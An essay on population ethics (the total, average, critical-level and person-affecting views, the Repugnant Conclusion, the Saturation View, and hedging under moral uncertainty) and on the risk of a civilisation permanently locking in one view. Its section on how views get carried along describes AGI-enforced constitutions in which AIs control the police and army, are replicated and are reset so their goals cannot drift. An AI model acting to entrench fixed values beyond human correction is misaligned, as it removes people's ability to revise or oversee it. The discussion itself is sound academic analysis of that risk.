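# The risk of locking in a wrong population ethics before reflection

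## How could one answer in population ethics become permanent?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with ranking outcomes that differ in who exists, how many people exist and how well they live. It bears on how many children to have and on how bad human extinction would be. Philosophers disagree deeply about it, and some worry that a civilisation able to settle other star systems might permanently adopt one answer, or one account of what makes a life go well, before it has thought enough. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, described the general danger of fixing values too early in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, he and Fin Moorhouse put misguided population ethics near the top of a list of ways in which a rich, free and peaceful future could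 still lose most of its value.

### Four views and what each costs

Suppose an outcome contains N people whose average wellbeing is Q, where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. On the total view, the better outcome is the one with more total wellbeing, N × Q. On the average view, only Q matters. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds a set positive level α, so an outcome's value is N × (Q − α). Setting α to zero gives the total view, as the survey *Population Ethics*, part of an online guide to utilitarianism, points out. Person-affecting views have no such formula. Their defenders judge outcomes by how they affect particular people and hold that adding happy people is not in itself an improvement.

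A small case pulls the four apart. Ten people are alive and must choose between four futures. The critical level is 2.

| Future | Who lives, and how well | Total | Average | Value above critical level | Each of the original ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the ten at 10 | 100 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| B | the ten at 9, ten new people at 13 | 220 | 11 | 180 | 9 |
| C | the ten and 40 new people, all at 8 | 400 | 8 | 300 | 8 |
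| D | the ten and 490 new people, all at 1 | 500 | 1 | −500 | 1 |

D is best on the total view, B on the average view and C on the critical-level view. On a simple person-affecting view A is best, because every other future leaves the original ten worse off and, if existing cannot be better for someone than never existing, the new people do not gain by being created.

Future D has the same structure as what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any world, however good, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. The total view implies this directly, but Parfit also reached it without assuming the total view. If ten people have a welfare level of 10, adding ten more at 6 without harming anyone hardly seems to make things worse. Moving everyone to 9 then seems like an improvement, because it raises the total from 160 to 180, raises the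 average from 8 to 9, and removes the inequality. Anyone who accepts both steps must conclude that twenty people at 9 are better than ten at 10. Repeating the steps often enough leads to an enormous population with welfare barely above zero.

The other views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but have troubling implications of their own. On the average view, if ten people are at 10, adding one person in torment at −10 is better than adding ten people at a pleasant 6, because the first leaves an average of about 8.2 and the second an average of 8. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Critical-level views have a similar problem. If the level is 2, adding one life at −10 subtracts 12 from the total, while adding thirteen lives at 1, each worth living, subtracts 13. A person-affecting theorist who says that existence can never be better or worse for anyone has trouble explaining why it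 is bad to create a life of unrelenting suffering. Some philosophers replace the critical level with a range, inside which a new life makes the outcome neither better nor worse nor exactly as good. This avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion, but it makes the small idyllic world incomparable with the vast drab one rather than better.

Several impossibility theorems prove that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle on a list of intuitively compelling ones, such as avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who picks a theory, including a civilisation about to commit itself to one, therefore has to choose which plausible principle to give up. *Population Ethics* argues from a utilitarian standpoint that the theorems count in favour of the total view, because it satisfies every principle except avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who finds that conclusion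 intolerable can read the same proofs as a reason to give up a different principle.

Assigning a value to Q requires a view of what wellbeing is, which is also disputed. Hedonists say it consists of good and bad conscious experiences, and preference-satisfactionists say it consists in getting what one wants. On an objective list view, goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also count in their own right. These accounts mostly support the same ways of helping people today, since money, health and education increase wellbeing on all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this agreement happens to hold in present circumstances and would end once a civilisation could design new kinds of beings. It could create beings that are blissful but know nothing, or beings that get everything they want but feel very little.

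MacAskill, who has done most to publicise the danger of fixing an answer too early, leans towards one of the contested answers himself. Michael Plant (2023), in the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, reports that the book argues for the total view. Because MacAskill takes moral uncertainty into account, he ends up with a critical-level view whose level is "low but positive", which Plant regards as practically identical. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, MacAskill gave as one of his reasons that if it is bad to create a life of extreme suffering, it is hard to see why creating a wonderful life should not, symmetrically, be good. He also called population ethics one of the hardest areas in moral philosophy. Plant complains that the book defends the total view in only about four pages, though many philosophers still regard it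 as a non-starter. Hyde (2023) is similarly unimpressed by the book's acceptance of the Repugnant Conclusion, for which he finds a single reason, that the premises leading to it are almost beyond dispute. MacAskill's view is consistent with his warning, since he writes in the 2025 essays that committing today to any particular vision of the future, which would include his own, would be a great mistake.

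### What counts as lock-in

MacAskill prefers the definition of global value lock-in from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, lock-in happens at a point in time if two conditions hold. Before that point, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

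Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by how likely change is. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) had described it as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change, which leaves out a ruler who could change course at any time but never will. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their newer definition covers two very different cases. One is someone who rashly freezes a first guess, which is the worry about population ethics. The other is a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

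They mainly claim that lock-in is feasible. Given artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, they think institutions could hold a chosen set of values for millions of years, and more likely than not for trillions if no alien civilisation interferes. They say much less about whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

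### How a view gets carried along

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues that values have always shifted in the past because people die, cannot choose what their successors will believe, and suffer invasions, revolts and inventions they did not foresee. Technology could remove each of these causes, and he describes several ways this might happen. In each of them, an answer about population or wellbeing could be locked in along with other values without anyone having argued for it.

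The most direct way to make one answer permanent is to write it into a constitution that an AGI enforces. A dominant country, company or alliance could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It could then give that AGI control of the police and the army, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It could store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident would destroy them all. As later systems learned and changed, it could reload the original AGI to check that they still had their original goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, in place of the Supreme Court. Two rival powers could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way.

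Such a constitution could settle population ethics without a clause on it. If it guaranteed every citizen a high standard of living, and permitted new citizens only where the guarantee could be met, it would work much like a critical-level view. If it protected everyone against harm but didn't mention people who might yet exist, it would come close to a person-affecting view. Its drafters might think of both as ordinary welfare law. The constitution could last even if its values were incoherent, because, as Finnveden and colleagues note, a value system that falls apart under philosophical reflection could survive if the institution prevented philosophical progress. Every known theory of population ethics violates some compelling principle, so an institution that feared drift in its values would have a motive to prevent such progress.

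A ruler who does not age, or who exists as software, can hold power with the same basic values indefinitely. MacAskill imagines a Stalin able to copy his mind until he filled the Politburo, the police and the army. How much rulers' deaths have mattered historically is less clear. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. Coups and wars remove most dictators first, so immortality would lock in little unless something also prevented coups and wars. Even without dictators, long life matters for population ethics because, where resources are finite, very long lives for existing people leave less room for others. If each extra century adds less wellbeing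 to a life than the last, a future with a few very old people loses most of its possible value on the total view. On a critical-level view, the opposite policy of creating vast numbers of happy but very brief lives might be worse than creating no one. A society that simply cured ageing and let everyone live on would already have partly chosen between these policies.

An answer could also become permanent if people design their successors to accept it. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, whose makers will choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die and new ones grow up with better ideas. If moral progress works like that, designing the next generation to agree with this one would end it, even without surveillance or a secret police.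 Views of wellbeing seem especially easy to lock in this way. Suppose designers assume that wellbeing is getting what one wants, and build beings who want little and get it. Those beings would sincerely report that their lives are going well, so they would never make the complaints that might have revealed a mistake.

People may also be able to edit their own minds. A religious believer could choose unshakeable faith, or a party loyalist could choose to stay loyal whatever the evidence, and the change would be self-sustaining if it included a desire to keep it. MacAskill adds that social pressure might push ordinary people to make themselves permanently reject views their community finds abhorrent. Many people react this way to the Repugnant Conclusion, which the total view implies. If a generation made that revulsion permanent, or permanently removed it, the debate over the total view would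 end without establishing whether the view is correct.

Allocating space could lock in an answer with less intention than any other route. MacAskill thinks it plausible that a settled star system would be far easier to defend than to conquer. If so, whoever holds a system at the start can hold it indefinitely, and the first division of property could become permanent without a world government. That division could come soon after an explosion in AI capability, since sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take perhaps minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Allocating systems first come, first served would favor whoever was most eager to expand, and an auction would favor the richest. Equal shares for everyone alive sounds fairest, but it would give nothing to people who do not exist yet and would leave the size of the future population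 to the shareholders' private wishes. From some environmentalist perspectives, any large-scale settlement would be a disaster, while on the total view, leaving the galaxy untouched would waste nearly all of it.

None of these arrangements has to be perfect at first. A government secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for twenty more, and then use those twenty to gain another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before the technology for permanent control exists.

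MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so he is claiming that a good part of the uncertainty about how well things will eventually go will be settled within decades. The estimate is his personal judgement, not the output of a model, and it covers every kind of value, with no separate figure for population ethics. It also depends on his assumption that AGI is at least reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would set off explosive technological growth. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. If AGI came much later, or changed things slowly, most of the lock-in mechanisms would still be possible, but there would be more time to think before they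 arrived.

### Hanson's objection

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson criticises the argument as it stood in MacAskill's 2022 book. He writes that MacAskill conflates two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, and long competition makes the fittest values the most common. Hanson thinks the book's dramatic predictions are about the takeover, and that the book does not justify them. He argues that immortality is not enough for stable values, because firms, cities and nations can outlive any member and still change their values all the time, and software never dies but still changes and decays. Immortality is not enough for conquest either, since immortals can compete with one another. The only scenario he finds remotely adequate is one in which a single AI suddenly outstrips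 everyone, and he doubts that it will happen. He adds that even a successful conqueror would meet rival alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

The best reply is in *AGI and Lock-in*, which lists Hanson's review among earlier discussions. Nations change because leaders die, citizens rebel, neighbours invade and inventions upset the balance, and the paper examines what would remove each of these causes. Its case for stability does not rest on immortality. Software decays when nobody maintains it against a fixed standard, but an institution could correct copying errors, regularly reset its AIs to a tested earlier state, and have several copies judge each hard case independently. This would require only human-level AI, not a sudden leap to superintelligence, but some actor or coalition would have to become dominant. The paper largely agrees with Hanson about aliens, but answers that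 a lock-in lasting a billion years is long enough to matter.

The reply rebuts the claim that stable values are unattainable, but it gives less reason to think they are likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. The scenario MacAskill added in 2025, in which space is divided among many secure owners, better supports his case on this point because it requires neither a conqueror nor an AI with perfectly fixed goals.

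Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to restrain competition between cultures while humanity deliberates (the "long reflection"). Hanson replies that central powers that strong seem to risk causing lock-in themselves, a danger he says MacAskill does not consider. He would rather trust competition, which he expects to produce convergence much more slowly. But competition favors groups that multiply quickly and claim territory early over groups that keep their numbers low and their living standards high, regardless of which policy is better. The result could be a universe as crowded as future D, even if nobody is persuaded of the total view.

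## How much could be lost if the wrong view were fixed?

Suppose a civilisation controls a fixed stock of stars that can support either of two populations. Future A has 10³⁰ lives at a welfare level of 1. Future B has 10²⁷ lives at a level of 100, so it has a thousandth as many people, each a hundred times better off.

| View | Value of A | Value of B | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
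| Total | 10³⁰ | 10²⁹ | B forfeits nine-tenths of the value |
| Critical level of 2 | −10³⁰ | 9.8 × 10²⁸ | A is worse than an empty universe |
| Average | 1 | 100 | A scores a hundredth of B |

The critical-level verdict is very sensitive to the level chosen. A and B come out equal at a level of about 0.9, and above 1 every life in A counts against it. If two people both want a "low but positive" level, as MacAskill does, but choose levels less than half a point apart, one could judge A the better future while the other judges it a disaster.

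*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* explains that on any view that averages, which of two additions to a population is better can depend on who already exists. Suppose 10³⁰ aliens live elsewhere at a level of 200. Adding B would lower the overall average to about 199.9, and adding A would lower it to about 100.5, so the average view would now recommend leaving the stars empty.

A person-affecting view doesn't score either future. If nobody in A or B exists yet, and the two populations have no members in common, neither choice is worse for any of them, so only the effects on people alive today matter. If the 10²⁷ people in B would also exist in A, each of them would have 99 fewer points of welfare in A. On this view, the extra lives in A don't make up for that loss, so B is better.

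All of this assumes that the welfare numbers measure the right thing. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective list view, that future may lack almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, the opposite mistake would be to fill the universe with people who strive, achieve, understand and form friendships. If a happiness machine produced, say, a thousand times as much happiness per unit of energy as these people, filling the universe with them instead would waste 99.9% of its resources.

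### The argument of *No Easy Eutopia*

Moorhouse and MacAskill generalise from cases like these in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay in the 2025 series. They use gambles to define a scale of value that many moral views can share. Extinction is worth 0, and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. Any other future is worth p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. They call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth at least 0.5.

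Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, on a restored Earth or beyond it, with no war and very little animal suffering. If this future is worth less than 0.5, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1, then a coin toss between those two is better than getting the utopia for certain. That sounds absurd, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. They add that taking such a gamble could still be wrong, since we may have duties not to impose large risks on others.

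"No Easy Eutopia" calls a moral view "fussy" if, on that view, a mostly-great future is very unlikely (below 1%, say), assuming humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcome. The paper argues that nearly every plausible view is fussy.

One argument uses a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each taking a random value between 0 and 1. Population ethics might be one factor, the account of wellbeing another, and the treatment of digital minds a third. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the product is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. One low score can remove most of a future's value even when the others are high. For example, the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. With five factors, the 99.99th percentile of value is about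 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that.

That result depends heavily on the number of factors and their independence. With three factors, between 4% and 5% of futures would be mostly great. If all five factors always took the same value, so that a society that got one thing right got everything right, the figure would be about 13%. The model shows how one error could undo a good future, but not how likely that is.

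The more systematic argument is based on how the greatest achievable value grows with resources. On a linear view, such as the total view, twice the resources allow twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's possible reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Settling every reachable galaxy would not be enough to achieve most of that value either. Each region contributes independently on such a view, so there is some best way to use a given amount of matter and energy, and the best future repeats it almost everywhere. If few other uses are even half as good, most ways of filling the universe with happy people would lose most of the possible value.

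The evidence that the best uses are so much better than the rest is indirect. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all follow distributions with a few enormous values, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of experiences does too. They quote Dostoevsky on moments of bliss for which one might give up ten years of life, and cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But these are human memories, which are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. They argue more convincingly that someone unsure whether the distribution has a long tail should already expect one, because the possible extreme values dominate the average.

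Many people reject linear views because of what they imply about risk. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to the solar system. The natural alternative is a bounded view, on which value can approach a ceiling but never pass it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are also fussy, meaning that few possible futures come close to the best, even though much less than the whole universe might seem enough to get near the ceiling.

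Suppose first that the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, including any aliens. The universe is so large that humanity's contribution covers only a tiny stretch of a smooth curve, which is almost straight, so in practice the view is linear again.

Suppose instead that the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and that one happy star system is enough to get halfway to it. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad. If it totals them separately, the value of a future might be f(goods) − f(bads), where f(x) = x/(x + 1) and x is the number of star systems. A civilisation that spread over all 10²² reachable stars but put one star's worth of resources to bad use would score almost 1 for its goods and lose 0.5 for its bads. Its total would be just under 0.5, slightly too low to count as mostly great.

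### Which views escape

Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that one kind of bounded view is probably easygoing. It subtracts bads from goods before applying the curve, so a little suffering in a vast good civilisation hardly matters. But they find the view implausible for other reasons. It implies that if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by many more galaxies of happiness, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would raise the value of the future from no better than extinction to mostly great. If the view also sets no limit on how bad a future can be, it tends to favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a near-best one.

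These problems are real, but every theory in population ethics has problems, including the linear view. The easygoing views are a small share of the possible views, but that doesn't show they are improbable. Someone who finds the subtract-first view more believable than its rivals can consistently hold it and regard a common-sense utopia as mostly great.

Other views avoid the argument's conclusion because the argument doesn't cover them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that can rank any two gambles and that obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory. They acknowledge that the first requirement is a very substantive assumption. It excludes many person-affecting views, as well as views on which some populations are incomparable, such as those that replace the critical level with a range. A person-affecting view that did assign numerical values to outcomes might be the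 most easygoing of all, since a common-sense utopia could give everyone now alive most of what they could ever have. The average view doesn't require billions of galaxies either, provided there are no aliens numerous enough to dominate the average, but it still requires the highest attainable welfare per person.

Humanity might hit even a narrow target. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are everywhere because people set out to build them. MacAskill is not optimistic that people will do the same for the future as a whole. His view is roughly that humanity has at least an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be worth less than 10% of the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing every risk to survival would gain 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1),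 and making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9). The 10% is a personal judgement about values in general, like his estimate of how much will be settled this century.

The fractions can also mislead readers about what such a future would be like. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could be a world like ours with all the harm and pain removed, and he warns against picturing it as barren or hollow.

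### The Saturation View

All the views so far take the list of candidate theories as given. In April 2026 MacAskill added a theory, developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in a Forethought draft called *The Saturation View*. The draft starts from what he calls the monoculture problem. In an imagined world called Variety, a vast number of people live excellent lives, all different and some slightly better than others. In a second world, Homogeneity, the same number of people exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but almost every standard theory ranks it lower.

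The proof needs two principles, Pareto and Anonymity. Under Pareto, if the same people exist in two worlds, and some are better off in one and nobody is worse off, that world is better. Under Anonymity, two worlds with the same number of people at each welfare level are equally good. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member, while leaving their lives as different as before, is an improvement by Pareto. The improved world has as many people at each level as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. Similarly, none of the scores for future B would change if its 10²⁷ people were all copies of one person.

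To avoid this result, the Saturation View makes the value of an experience depend partly on how many similar experiences exist. MacAskill pictures the possible kinds of experience as points on an unlit colour wheel, with a lamp at each point. Each good experience adds current to the lamps at and near its point, and each equal addition of current brightens a lamp less than the one before. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus a total calculated the same way for bad ones.

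His simplified version has nine cells in a square, and a cell that receives current x has brightness x/(x + 1). Sixty units of one kind of happiness, placed at the middle of one side, spread over six cells and give a value of about 5.5. Six hundred units give about 5.9. No amount of that one kind can reach 6, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, each kind of experience would light only a tiny part of the wheel, so a universe of copies would have almost none of the possible value.

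The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can add only a limited amount of value, however many there are. MacAskill acknowledges that he chose this assumption largely because it gives the right answer. He still accepts one version of the conclusion, in which the vast population has lives full of intense joys and sufferings that almost cancel out.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits nobody. In *The Saturation View*, a later post replying to commenters, MacAskill answers that most people would not want their own lives to be one perfect moment repeated forever, even if they never got bored. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, the same preference should apply across lives. That premise is controversial, and anyone who rejects it can keep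 Thornley's objection.

Like the average view, this view makes the value of a new life depend on the lives of strangers. A deeply happy life adds almost nothing if enough similar lives exist in distant galaxies. According to Forethought's draft, such overlap would be rare, and value would add up almost normally until the number of near-copies became astronomical. In an infinite universe, though, every kind of experience might already exist without limit, leaving nothing for humanity to add. MacAskill admits that our universe may well be like this. He leans towards using infinitesimal numbers, so that a new happy life could still break a tie between otherwise equal worlds.

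MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the view is how it handles very bad worlds. If suffering saturates as happiness does, adding more eventually makes the world almost no worse. In the nine-cell version, raising the suffering in one cell from a million units to two million lowers the value of the world by about 0.0000005. A single pleasure of 0.001 in a cell with no other happiness adds about 0.001, so on this view the world improves if both happen. MacAskill calls this the problem of "cheap suffering". Adding up suffering without a limit would avoid it, but then even a tiny chance of vast enough suffering could outweigh near-certain bliss on any scale. He says he knows of no view that avoids extremely implausible results here.

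In 2022 MacAskill was defending something close to the total view. Four years later he had drafted a rival theory, the Saturation View, on which the total view's ideal future could be nearly worthless. He expects the draft to change and doesn't ask anyone to adopt the theory outright, but a civilisation that had permanently committed itself in between would have done so without considering it. On the Saturation View, even a joyful and diverse future could miss most of the possible value if all its lives were recognisably human in origin, with none of the stranger minds that might exist.

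### Whether to fill the universe at all

The total view and the Saturation View both treat an empty galaxy as a missed opportunity, but suffering-focused philosophers think that filling it may be a mistake. Magnus Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, defends the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not in itself good. MacAskill claims that the two cases are symmetrical, but Vinding replies that several arguments support only the claim that creating a miserable life is bad. One is that suffering is a problem for whoever endures it, but the absence of pleasure isn't a problem if nobody exists to miss it. Another is that if happiness is just freedom from craving and distress, creating a happy life meets only needs that it also creates.

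Vinding's other challenge applies even to those who think new happy lives are good. A civilisation spread across galaxies would probably contain some extreme suffering, and even a tiny share of such a large population would be an enormous number of victims. He asks whether any amount of happiness elsewhere could outweigh the unrelenting agony of trillions of beings. In one study he cites, people on average thought a population was better than none only if it had at least three happy people for every unhappy one. In a pilot that asked about creating a new world, the median answer was 100 to 1. One of the researchers, replying to Vinding, cautioned that the answers change a great deal with the wording. The surveys show that reluctance to accept some people's misery for the sake of others' happiness is common, but they don't establish that this reluctance is correct.

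MacAskill replies that he takes these risks seriously and that, depending on one's values, they might be the top priority. In unpublished work that allows for moral uncertainty, he estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of comparable goods. He also expects future people to miss chances to create goods more often than they create bads, and he thinks the worst outcomes are hard to prevent. For these reasons he suspects that making good futures better is usually the higher priority, though he is "far from certain".

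This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness, but it doesn't answer the claim that no amount of happiness can compensate for extreme suffering. Suppose one life in every thousand in future B were torment, as intensely bad as the others are good. With a weight of 10 on suffering, B would still keep about 99% of its value. For someone who accepts Vinding's stronger claim, B would be worse than an empty universe, because 10²⁴ people would be in torment.

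## Can we hedge between the views instead of settling which is right?

A civilisation deciding what to do with the stars might try to avoid relying on a single view of population ethics. It could give every view some weight and choose the option that does best overall, or it could divide the stars among people who hold different views and let them trade. If either approach worked, a mistake in population ethics would do much less harm.

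### Weighing the views together

The first approach copies the usual method for decisions under uncertainty, which multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability. Here the probabilities are credences, or degrees of confidence, in moral views. If c₁ is someone's credence in the first view and V₁(x) is the value of option x on that view, the expected moral value of x is

EMV(x) = c₁V₁(x) + c₂V₂(x) + … + cₖVₖ(x)

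and the best option is the one with the highest sum. An option can win even if most views rank it lower, provided the others rank it far higher.

In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord worked out what this method recommends when the views disagree about population. As the populations at stake grow, its recommendations come to match those of the total view and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks these views very unlikely to be true.

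Suppose 10¹⁰ people live at a welfare level of 10 and could add n lives at a level of 5. On the total view this gains 5n. On the average view it loses 5n/(10¹⁰ + n), which stays below 5 however large n becomes. To combine the two figures we need a common scale, and a natural one makes the views agree about the people who already exist. Raising each of them by one point adds 10¹⁰ to the total and 1 to the average, so one point of average should count for as much as 10¹⁰ points of total. Someone with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view then gets these results:

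| Lives added | Gain on the total view × 1% | Loss on the average view × 99% | Higher expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | Not adding |
| 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁹ | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | Not adding |
| 10¹² | 5.0 × 10¹⁰ | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | Adding |
| 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² | 5.0 × 10¹⁰ | Adding, by a factor of 100 |

The balance tips at about 9.8 × 10¹¹ lives. A smaller credence in the total view would only move the tipping point further out.

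Greaves and Ord find the same pattern when the choice is whether to risk extinction or whether to settle space, and when the rival views include person-affecting ones. In their settlement example, which uses realistic numbers, people give up 10% of their quality of life for a century to start colonies on 100,000 planets. Each colony lasts 200,000 years and has a tenth of Earth's population, living half as well as people on Earth. The total view's case for going is 100 million times as strong as a person-affecting view's case for staying, so a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view is enough to favor going.

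Credence in critical-level views complicates this, because their stakes also grow without limit. Greaves and Ord show that someone's combined credence in these views acts like credence in a single view whose critical level is the credence-weighted average. The total view counts as one of them, with a critical level of zero. In the earlier example, future A has 10³⁰ lives at a welfare level of 1, and future B has 10²⁷ lives at 100. If someone divides their credence between the total view and a view with a critical level of 2, A ranks higher when the second view has less than about 45% of their credence, and B ranks higher when it has more. The method therefore fills the universe with either A or B rather than a compromise, and a shift of two percentage points in credence can change which one.

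Greaves and Ord leave out views on which some outcomes are incomparable. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) suggest handling mild cases by filling in the missing comparisons in every coherent way and choosing an option only if it wins each time. If the critical level of 2 is replaced with a range from 0 to 2, and that view gets half of the credence, the weighted average critical level could be anything from 0 to 1. A wins if the average is 0 and B wins if it is 1, so the method gives no verdict.

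### Choosing the scale

The result in the table depends on the exchange rate between average and total. If one point of average counted for only one point of total, 1% credence in the total view would be enough to justify adding a single life. Another approach gives the views equal influence by scaling them so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same size on each. With only two options, the view with 99% credence would then prevail however large n was. Greaves and Ord accept that the total view dominates only under some versions of this approach and in more complicated circumstances.

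MacAskill and colleagues argue that value can be compared across moral theories, since people have clear intuitions about many such comparisons, though some philosophers think the comparisons are meaningless. They also reject rules that give every theory an equal say, because these ignore what the theories are about. On their account, what we call a theory is a family of theories that rank options identically but differ in how much they imply is at stake. Someone who comes to believe that animals matter as much as humans might mean that animals matter far more than people suppose, or that humans matter far less, and can divide their credence between these views.

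This makes the comparison meaningful but doesn't determine which scale to use for the average view. The scale in the table makes the two views agree about existing people only while there are 10¹⁰ of them. Suppose the civilisation grows to 10²⁰ people, still at a level of 10. If it keeps the old scale, 1% credence in the total view justifies adding a single life at a level of 5. If it rescales the views to agree about its current members, the same credence justifies adding such lives only if it can add at least about 10²² of them. Writing the exchange rate between the views into a constitution would therefore settle much of population ethics, even if the civilisation believed it had left the question open.

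### Is the method fanatical?

Critics say that the method is fanatical because it lets tiny credences in high-stakes theories determine what we should do. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should, but has 1% credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. By itself, that 1% would apparently make lying the wrong choice under the method. The result is worse if he also has some credence, as he should, in a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, because then neither option has a defined value. MacAskill and colleagues reply that ordinary decision theory has the same problem, since nobody can be certain that churchgoing doesn't lead to an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to cover both cases, but admit that nobody has found a satisfactory one.

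The total view's influence doesn't depend on infinite values or tiny credences. Greaves and Ord think that, given the state of the debate, an honest enquirer should give the total and critical-level views a credence of at least 1% or so. They compare acting on that credence to insuring a house against an unlikely fire. The comparison suits their extinction example, in which people make a modest sacrifice, 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing, for a slightly safer future. It suits the example above less well, because adding 10¹² lives cuts average welfare from 10 to about 5, and someone 99% confident in the average view would be giving up half of what they think probably matters.

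The method also leads to its own version of the Repugnant Conclusion. However small someone's credence in the total and critical-level views, a large enough population living barely above the weighted average of those views' critical levels has a higher expected moral value than any given paradise. Greaves and Ord agree that this looks more like handing your wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward than like buying insurance. They would amend the method for extreme cases and keep it for ordinary ones.

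Instead of hedging, we could act on whichever view seems most likely. Greaves and Ord point out that if the leading view has only 10% of someone's credence, this can mean choosing an option they are 90% sure is much worse. This approach also makes the answer depend on how we count views. If we divide the total view into a hedonist version and a preference version, it may no longer rank first, even though nobody has become less confident in it.

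So the result doesn't justify abandoning expected moral value altogether, or adopting the total view now, since credences can change after a civilisation has filled the galaxies. The method also favours whichever view assigns the most value to what a given amount of energy can produce, and this applies to views about wellbeing too. Suppose hedonism and an objective list view agree that an ordinary flourishing life is worth 1, but a happiness machine that uses the same energy is worth 1,000 on hedonism and nothing on the objective list view. Any credence in hedonism above 0.1% then favours the machines. If an objective list theorist thinks of a mind whose understanding would be worth a million, the recommendation reverses, so hedging would depend on who had imagined the most valuable beings.

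### Dividing the stars

Trade between people with different views doesn't require a common scale for comparing those views, because each person judges a bargain by their own. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third essay in the *Better Futures* series, presents trade as the most likely route to a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. In its main example, most people want something like the common-sense utopia and a minority accept the total view. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, none of which the majority wanted. The minority gives up only one galaxy in about 20 billion. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that each side might get 99.99% of what it would want if it controlled everything.

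The bargain works because the two groups want different things. Similar gains are possible if one group cares about nearby places and another doesn't, or if one wants results soon and another can wait. Groups can also use the same resources to get what each wants. A hedonist who wants bliss and an objective list theorist who wants wisdom might agree to create beings that have both.

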